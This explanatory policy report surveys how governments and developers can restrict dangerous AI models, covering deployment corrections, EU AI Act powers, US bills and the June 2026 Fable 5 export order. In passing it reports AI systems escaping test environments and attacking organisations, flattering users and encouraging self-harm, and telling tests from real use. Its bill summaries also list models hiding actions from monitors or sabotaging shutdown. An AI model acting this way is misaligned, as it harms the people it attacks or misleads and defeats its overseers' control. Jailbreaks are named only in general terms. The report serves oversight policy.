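# Graduated government interventions against dangerous AI models

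## What lies between leaving a dangerous AI model alone and shutting it down?

Graduated intervention is a government's use of increasingly severe measures against an AI model found to be dangerous. The mildest is a request for information, and the most severe is full suspension, which makes the model unavailable to everyone. In between, a government can tell the developer to block a single capability, limit access to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, cap usage, or withdraw one version or feature. These intermediate measures matter because the models are general-purpose. Suspending a model to stop it from helping hackers, for example, also stops people from using it to write code, draft contracts and tutor schoolchildren.

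Developers' tests before release miss some dangers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with more than 100 contributing experts, found that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A model can also become more dangerous after release, when its developer updates it or users work out how to connect it to new tools. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for regulating the most capable models, therefore recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information appears. It described the choice at release as a range from no restriction to no deployment, with deployment under safeguards in the middle.

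### How a model reaches its users

Most people who use a commercial AI model don't have a copy of it. They send requests to servers that store its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and receive answers. The developer or a cloud partner controls the servers for such a hosted model and can change or withdraw access.

Claude Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, reached users by several routes at once. Anthropic ran it in its own apps and on its own developer platform, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic 2026) also lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Amazon's cloud, AWS, offered the model through Bedrock, Amazon's own service, and through a platform that Anthropic operates on AWS (AWS 2026). Users could also reach it through other companies' products, such as GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, where it stayed off for business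 customers until an administrator enabled it (GitHub 2026).

Access can be changed at each of these points, though not always by the same party. The developer can act alone for its direct customers, by closing an account, swapping one version for another or tightening a filter, but it needs help elsewhere. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after the launch, it had to ask AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*. GitHub removed the model from Copilot the same day and left the other Claude models running.

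Open-weight models are harder to withdraw, because anyone can download the weights and run them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but existing copies keep working and their owners can share them.

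A hosted model also has safeguards that users can remove from an open-weight model. The most important for this subject are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. AWS described Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 but without the classifiers, and available only to a small group of customers. Users of an open-weight model can trivially disable such filters, as Casper and colleagues point out, and can also retrain the model until it stops refusing.

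Classifiers block some harmless requests and let some harmful ones through. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. Some users find jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If that is right, a regulator who insists on a perfect block is in effect requiring a shutdown, and anyone who wants a milder intervention has to say how much harmful use is tolerable.

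### Five kinds of correction

The idea of a graded response to a model already in use goes back to O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, which they wrote at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They borrowed the framework from incident response in cybersecurity, and many of the individual tools from an earlier paper by Toby Shevlane and colleagues on evaluating models for extreme risks. What they added was a plan for using those tools after release, in an emergency, on all or part of a model. They sort the tools into five kinds:

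1. Restrict users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, by internet address or after an identity check. Or it does the reverse and keeps an allowlist, so that named users retain access when everyone else loses it.
2. Limit frequency. The developer caps the number of prompts users may submit in a given time, the calls the model may make to other software, the number of its users, or the number of applications that run on it.
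3. Restrict capabilities or features. The developer filters out answers that look like malware or viral genomes, shortens the text the model can take into account at once, stops customers from retraining it, or limits its freedom to set itself new sub-goals. It can also try to train a dangerous capability away.
4. Restrict uses. The developer forbids high-stakes applications, replaces the general model with narrower versions for particular jobs, or cuts it off from tools such as a web browser.
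5. Shut the model down. Even this has degrees: the developer can pull the model from the market, cut the power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve.

The measures on the list become more severe towards shutdown, but only roughly. An allowlist of a dozen names is far harsher than a filter for malware, although the allowlist belongs to the first kind and the filter to the third. The paper presents the five kinds as measures a developer can combine as the case requires. For instance, a developer might let outside auditors retrain the model and use it in full, while everyone else gets a limited version that they can't retrain.

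Some of the tools are also weaker than their names suggest. Paying customers are easy to identify, but people who use the model through someone else's application are not, unless the application's maker checks their identities and shares the data. The most common way to train away a capability, in which human raters reward good answers, teaches the model to avoid dangerous outputs but doesn't remove the underlying ability, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Jailbreaks can therefore still bring that ability out.

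A company can respond to a dangerous model by shutting it down, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta did with its science model Galactica after three days. But hardly anyone had come to depend on either. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to grow more reluctant as other businesses build on their models, because a shutdown breaks those businesses' products, drives customers to competitors and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. A company might be more willing to take a narrower measure.

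One of their invented scenarios shows how these tools could be used. A company raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send to its model. The old cap had made AI agents (programs that prompt the model repeatedly to carry out a long task) stall a few minutes into each hour. With the higher cap, they keep running, and startups sell them to the public. Then journalists discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and it emerges that a network of agents is stealing trade secrets about American computer chips. The company's security team restores the old cap for everyone except customers already listed as safety-critical, such as emergency services, and informs customers and the relevant government agencies. Over several months, the team identifies the culprits, adds further restrictions and tracking, and then lifts the cap.

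The cap works here because the abuse depends on volume. It would not stop someone who needs only one good answer, such as a design for a pathogen. Output filters are better suited to that danger, according to the paper. The cap also hurts startups whose legitimate products needed the higher limit, and they must now wait several months for its return. Emergency services are exempt only because the company drew up its list before anything went wrong.

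O'Brien and colleagues wrote for developers, and they mention governments mostly as bodies to alert or as bodies that might one day require companies to have a plan. They also excluded models with public weights, for which they judged the restrictions "largely unenforceable", with one partial exception. Large-scale use of any model needs a lot of computing power, which most operators rent, so a cloud provider can trace who is running a harmful open-weight model on its machines and turn that copy off, though it can't do this for a copy on someone's own hardware.

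Governments began using these tools themselves in 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an order that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes as unprecedented. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department applied export controls both to models and to providing access to them, then authorised release to specific trusted partners. Later that month OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners already approved by the government, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). All of these measures restrict who can use a model, the first of the five kinds of intervention.

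The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes that the government tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence and give it a fixed time to repair the safeguard. The government would escalate only if the repair failed, and then in steps, such as extra safeguards on writing software exploits or tiered access to the most capable models.

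A government is also less able than a developer to use these tools precisely. The developer has its own logs and can try a filter one afternoon, then drop it the next morning if it blocks too much. A government has to write its orders in the categories its law provides, which may not match anything the developer's systems can detect.

### What sanctions have to do with it

Governments have very little experience of restricting AI models, but a great deal of experience of restricting people, firms and states through sanctions. One widely used database holds almost 200 sanctions cases. Sanctions also involve a similar choice between broad and targeted restrictions. *Comprehensive* sanctions fall on an entire country and its population, with harmful humanitarian consequences. Targeted sanctions, often called smart sanctions, single out particular people, organisations, regions or sectors, and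 the overview in *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) defines them by this attempt to discriminate between targets and everyone else. Fully suspending a model resembles comprehensive sanctions because it stops a hacker from using the model by cutting off every user.

Scholars of sanctions distinguish between coercing a target, constraining it, and sending a signal. In *How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk argue that a sanction should be judged by the aim it actually had. They report that sanctions meant to constrain or signal work nearly three times as often as those meant to coerce.

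Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour. The threat of sanctions reportedly contributed to President Salva Kiir's decision to sign South Sudan's peace agreement in 2015. Similarly, a government could keep a restriction in place until an AI developer repairs a safeguard, lets outside testers in or hands over information. The developer can end such a restriction by meeting its conditions.

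Sanctions can also constrain their targets. Biersteker and van Bergeijk regard a group like al-Qaeda as almost impossible to coerce, so sanctions against it aim to make its activities harder and more expensive whatever its members want. A cap on prompts or a block on exploit-writing does the same to people who misuse a model. It doesn't need their agreement, and it succeeds if misuse becomes slower, more expensive or rarer. But it is hard to know when to lift a constraint, since the people it hinders may still be active.

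The remaining aim is to signal that the target has broken a norm, including to others who might be tempted to do the same. For AI, these are mostly other developers. They can learn what to fix only if they can tell what the offence was, which was difficult in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern. The company believed that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

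One measure can serve several aims. An asset freeze may press a financier to stop funding terrorism, and may also leave the group with less money if the financier refuses. Likewise, requiring a company to turn off its model's ability to write exploits slows attackers immediately and gives the company a reason to build a better filter. If the company never builds one, the measure has failed to coerce it but may still be worth keeping because it slows attackers.

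The comparison with sanctions is particularly weak in one respect, because states and AI developers respond differently to pressure. States under sanctions resist by shifting workers and capital into other sectors and finding other trading partners, and they sometimes gain popular support at home. A developer usually obeys. Anthropic received its directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was removing access, though it publicly disputed the government's grounds. The poor record of sanctions at coercion is therefore a bad guide to whether a company will comply with an order from its own government. Biersteker and van Bergeijk stress that trade sanctions can only hurt a target that traded heavily with the country imposing them, and few targets are as exposed as a company whose offices, staff and servers are all within the government's reach. A developer that operates in a rival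 country and publishes its weights for anyone to download is much closer to a state under sanctions.

O'Brien and colleagues also worry about models that deceive people or seek power on their own, without a malicious user. Disapproval has no effect on the model itself, so the government can only constrain it or press the developer to repair it.

Most often, the person to be stopped is one of the developer's customers, and the government orders the developer to stop them. The developer is then in the position of a bank ordered to freeze assets. It is not the target and wants to avoid trouble, but it has to pick out the few customers the order covers from the many it does not. A bank that cannot tell whether an account belongs to a listed person has a strong incentive to close it. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, and it closed both models to everyone.

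## Which partial measures can governments order?

The United States had no statute on dangerous AI models in June 2026, so the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The European Union has one, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, take measures ranging from asking a developer for documents to having a model recalled. Members of Congress have made four proposals for similar powers, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

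### How a case proceeds under the EU AI Act

The Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office. Companies that put such models on the EU market, which the Act calls providers, must keep technical documentation and respect copyright. Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The most capable models may pose a *systemic risk*, meaning serious harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread across the EU. Their providers must therefore also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft.

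These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, request measures and impose fines. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A case usually begins with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for documents it already has to keep and for anything else needed to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company is responsible for their mistakes.

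If the replies don't settle whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can test the model itself, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, where the member states sit. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, without showing that earlier answers were insufficient. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its API (the interface other software uses to send it requests) or by other means, including the source code.

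The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three things the Commission may request "where necessary and appropriate". It may ask the provider to comply with its documentation, copyright and representation duties. It may ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

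The Commission can ask for mitigation only after an evaluation with a worrying result, but the law sets no separate evidence threshold for restriction, withdrawal or recall. Read literally, it lets the Commission ask for a recall on less evidence than it needs to ask for a better filter. In practice, EU law requires proportionality, and a company would challenge a recall based only on correspondence, so the Commission would presumably evaluate the model first.

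The Act also doesn't list the restrictions the Commission may choose from. Capping use, switching off a tool or limiting a model to vetted customers all seem to count as mitigation or restriction. This lets the Commission fit the measure to the danger, but companies don't know in advance what they might have to build.

#### Dialogue and binding commitments

At any of these stages, the AI Office may start a *structured dialogue* with the provider before making a formal request. Before an evaluation, the dialogue covers the provider's own testing and safeguards. Before a request for measures, the provider can use it to propose its own fix.

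Suppose a model turns out to be good at breaking into industrial control systems, and its provider offers to block such requests for everyone except vetted security firms. If the danger is a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can make that offer binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission gets an enforceable restriction without having to prove a breach, and the provider gets to design it. However, the decision also closes the case, so the Commission may need new grounds to act if the restriction turns out to be weak.

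#### A request backed by fines

Under Article 93 the Commission "requests" measures, but Article 101 lets it fine a provider that refuses one up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to false answers, denied access and breaches of the Act's other duties for general-purpose models. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side before fining it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

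For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine under Article 101 of the EU AI Act is €600 million. But the article sets no daily penalty for continued refusal, and the Commission cannot shut down a model itself. A provider with enough at stake could keep its model running and contest the order in court. Few companies are likely to try this, since a provider that wants to keep selling in Europe will have to deal with the regulator afterwards.

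#### The first cases

The Commission is using these powers for the first time against OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission began with the mildest stage, sending both companies requests for information, partly to find out whether the breaches had hit anyone in the EU. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

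The Commission may find it hard to take either case further, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the law covers models that escape a testing environment at all. Bloomberg's sources think it might, on the theory that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Even if they are right, the market measures in Article 93 would be of little use against the model in the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI hadn't released it and there was nothing to withdraw. A request to mitigate the risk, for example by isolating test systems better, would make more sense, but the Commission would have to evaluate the model first.

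### What the United States can do without a new law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review. It asks developers to submit their most advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Because the review is voluntary, officials cannot use it to forbid a release or attach conditions to one.

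Even so, OpenAI limited the first launch of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the government has in effect begun approving releases. For a short time, access to a leading model in the United States was limited to vetted users without anyone issuing an order. OpenAI may have agreed more readily because the Commerce Department had just shown, with Anthropic, what it could do to a company's models.

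An informal system like this is quick, and its restrictions can be lifted with a phone call, but a developer that never receives a written finding has nothing to appeal. In August, five Democratic senators complained about "unpredictable oversight" and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The White House has continued to set expectations informally. In December, its SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

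Older laws offer some firmer tools, though Congress wrote none of them for this purpose. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew every few years, lets the president require companies to fill government contracts before other orders and collect information from industry. President Biden used it in October 2023 to make developers of the most powerful models report their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The law works well for getting goods produced and information reported, but using it to make a developer disable one of a model's abilities would be a stretch.

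The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, has come closer to ordering a partial measure. In a 2023 settlement it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after alleging that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The ban covered one use of the technology and did not affect the company's other software. But the agency has to show an unfair or deceptive practice, and in this case it acted against a business that had deployed the system, several years after the trouble began. That makes it poorly suited to responding to a model that has just become dangerous.

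### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill is less drastic than its name suggests. It has a section on a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", which uses the vocabulary of O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper.

The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after the bill became law to write rules for developers. Every covered developer would need to be able to stop its model from running, cut off users' access, and shut the model down. It would also need to be able to suspend a single account, user or "use pattern" that it or the department had identified as risky. A use pattern could be, for example, a series of requests to probe hospital networks, so this power could work much like a restriction on a specific capability.

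The bill also lists finer measures, including throttling, disabling a single capability and moving customers to an earlier version, but the department only has to *consider* requiring them. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The department could therefore require a full set of graded tools or only the four abilities that the bill makes mandatory.

The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if their operators offer them to others through an interface, hosted service or similar mechanism and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A company that only publishes weights for download probably falls outside this definition, although the department would have to consider how systems are released when it updated the definitions each year.

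Before issuing an emergency order, the department would have to determine, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
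- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these count if they happen during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or other structured testing.

A coding agent that hid one failed step from its monitor would arguably qualify for the list, even if it caused no harm. A jailbreak that let anybody write ransomware probably wouldn't qualify until the victims' losses reached $100 million, although it is much closer to the kind of danger that led the government to act in June. The bill seems to be written mainly for AI systems that act on their own, and only secondarily for misuse by people.

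Lieu and Moran's bill also seems not to cover the Hugging Face breach that made it famous. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside a structured test, with an unreleased model. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure, which may explain the gap.

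After an incident, the department could order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and usage records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then verify. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the department did not respond within five days. The company could then go to a federal appeals court. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Thirty days of violating the emergency provisions could therefore cost up to $600 million, and the total would keep growing, unlike a fine under the EU's Article 101.

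The text contains no expiry date for an order and no duty to state what would end it. This is a serious omission for a measure meant to make a developer repair something.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, handled that problem better in the FRONTIER Act, which they also introduced in July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could "suspend or restrict" a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would lapse after 45 days, and would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and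 the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk had passed. At a hearing, the Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order.

The government could act when a model poses an *imminent catastrophic risk*, a present or impending danger that it will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The danger has to come from the model helping with a weapon, committing crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The government could therefore act on a jailbreak before anybody used it, which the Kill Switch Act would hardly allow, but only if the expected harm were that large. It could also act on models that a company has not released, because internal use is included. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private auditors, who would have 72 hours to report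 such a risk to the Secretary. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

The July version would also have made this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have protected companies against improvised orders, although an administration might have avoided the limit by citing another reason, such as espionage.

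Trahan has since revised the bill, and two stronger proposals have joined it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how early the government would step in:

- FRONTIER, in its revised form, contains no binding federal safety standards and relies on private auditors.
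- The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It too relies on private auditors. Hashim and colleagues see it as putting the administration's current practice into law.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

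Unlike the others, SAFE AI would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs that go into developing them, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. These partial measures would restrict how models are developed, while the tools described so far mostly limit how they are used.

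Their main complaint about the draft is its timetable. The Secretary could issue emergency halting orders, the most drastic measure, almost at once, but most of the milder measures would not be available for 18 months.

### Objections and replies

Critics of the mildest approach say it leaves companies to set their own rules. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, wrote to the Senate that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The sponsors of FRONTIER had already answered such criticism by presenting their bill as deliberately narrow. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), Representative Scott Peters, a supporter, called it "a targeted bill" that would replace a patchwork of fifty state regimes.

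That patchwork became the most contested point. As introduced, FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* called this a bold bet, since it would displace laws in California, New York and Illinois when the federal version might not survive review. Trahan gave way in November and now proposes to keep state laws that protect people better. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject any bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards, but that he uses the state laws to press the industry, asking whether it would rather be regulated by Washington or by fifty states.

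TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that business customers could suddenly lose a system they depend on. The bill partly addresses this by providing for notice to users and a possible move to an earlier version. But the notice could arrive at the same time as the shutdown, and the department is only required to consider the earlier version.

Anthropic circulated its own bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. The objection applies to any statute that replaces loose powers with defined ones. A clear trigger protects companies from arbitrary orders, but it also stops the government from acting when a danger doesn't match the definition.

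### The powers compared

| Power | Legal basis | Trigger | Can it be partial? | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (EU) | AI Act, Article 91 | Commission needs the information to assess compliance | Doesn't restrict the model | Yes, to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation (EU) | AI Act, Article 92 | Insufficient information, or investigation of a systemic risk | Doesn't restrict the model | No |
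| Compliance or mitigation measures (EU) | AI Act, Article 93 | Unmet duties, or a serious concern after an evaluation | Yes | No |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (EU) | AI Act, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | Yes | No |
| Fine (EU) | AI Act, Article 101 | Intentional or negligent breach, including refusal of a requested measure | Doesn't restrict the model | No |
| Review before release (US) | Executive Order 14409 | Developer agrees to take part | Yes, by limiting early access | Yes, GPT-5.6 |
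| Export-control directive (US) | Export control law, disputed | National security concern | Yes, by nationality | Yes, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Compulsory reporting (US) | Defense Production Act | National defence | Doesn't restrict the model | Yes, under a 2023 order, since revoked |
| Consumer protection order (US) | Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive practice | Yes, by use | Yes, against Rite Aid's facial recognition |
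| Emergency order (US) | AI Kill Switch Act, a bill | Covered incident outside testing | Yes | Not law |
| Order to suspend or restrict (US) | FRONTIER Act, a bill (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Not law |
| Approval before release (US) | MONITOR Act, a bill | Planned release of an advanced model | Possibly, if approval carries conditions | Not law |
| Blocked release, limits on development (US) | SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Unmet standards or unacceptable danger | Yes, for development limits | Not law |

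## What happened when the United States restricted two models in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide use.

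### The weeks before the order

American officials were uneasy about Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. In April the company had released an earlier Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for defending their own systems. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how officials then came to trust the company less. Officials approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get access. The company later told them that it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic says the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls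 before Fable 5 was out. Anthropic was also in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and officials had not objected. But several people said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials had made clear they would treat the launch as the first test of the president's new executive order on AI. Officials may have expected more deference than Anthropic thought it owed to a voluntary scheme.

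Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and is one of its largest investors, had found a jailbreak, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up with White House officials on a call planned for another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

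### Friday 12 June

The administration and Anthropic disagree about most of what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours in the morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company says that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. An official told Fox Business that the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic says there was no retreat, and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

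Amodei spoke to Bessent and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Politico's reconstruction, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), relies mostly on administration officials. By their account, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

Lutnick's letter arrived shortly after 5 p.m. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) carries the report by Bloomberg, which obtained a copy. Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence, "until further notice", before sending either model abroad or giving it to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under American export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any company incorporated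 elsewhere. The order therefore covered a hospital in London, a Canadian accountant working in Ohio and many of Anthropic's own engineers.

The restriction did not cover Americans using Fable 5 in the United States, but they also lost access because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality and a mistake could have been a crime.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, made the administration's case publicly, writing that a trusted partner of both sides had found a serious jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He compared what the jailbreak made available to a cyber weapon. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, the version without Fable 5's filters. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration felt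 it had "proof".

Semafor also reported concerns that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company. Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that the report has a single source.

Anthropic says Amazon had found a narrow gap and nothing that other models couldn't do. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws Fable 5 had found as few, minor and already known. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic checked the findings against other models. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too, including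 its small model Haiku 4.5.

Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta. She told Axios that the government's reaction seemed "way out of line" with the research. CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* that dozens of security practitioners called the controls misguided.

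Government testers at CAISI also examined Fable 5. Anthropic says they tested the launch safeguards and the improved ones that followed, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's summary, not a published CAISI finding, and it describes the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't show how serious CAISI thought Amazon's jailbreak was.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control arm, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reports. If Anthropic's summary is right, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards that officials had found inadequate, which is awkward for the administration. The two positions are compatible if the officials were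 really worried about the power of the underlying model and what the next jailbreak might release.

That may well have been their reasoning. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what attackers can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous capability at all. If the added risk is what counts, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is close to decisive, since an attacker whom Fable 5 turned away could have used Kimi. A government that looks only at capability can ignore the comparison. It would argue that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market passed the bar Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government. This sounds like a capability threshold, although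 nobody had published one.

Anthropic has better evidence than officials about the jailbreak itself. It named the models that matched Fable 5, while officials described a grave danger but published nothing that would let others check their claim.

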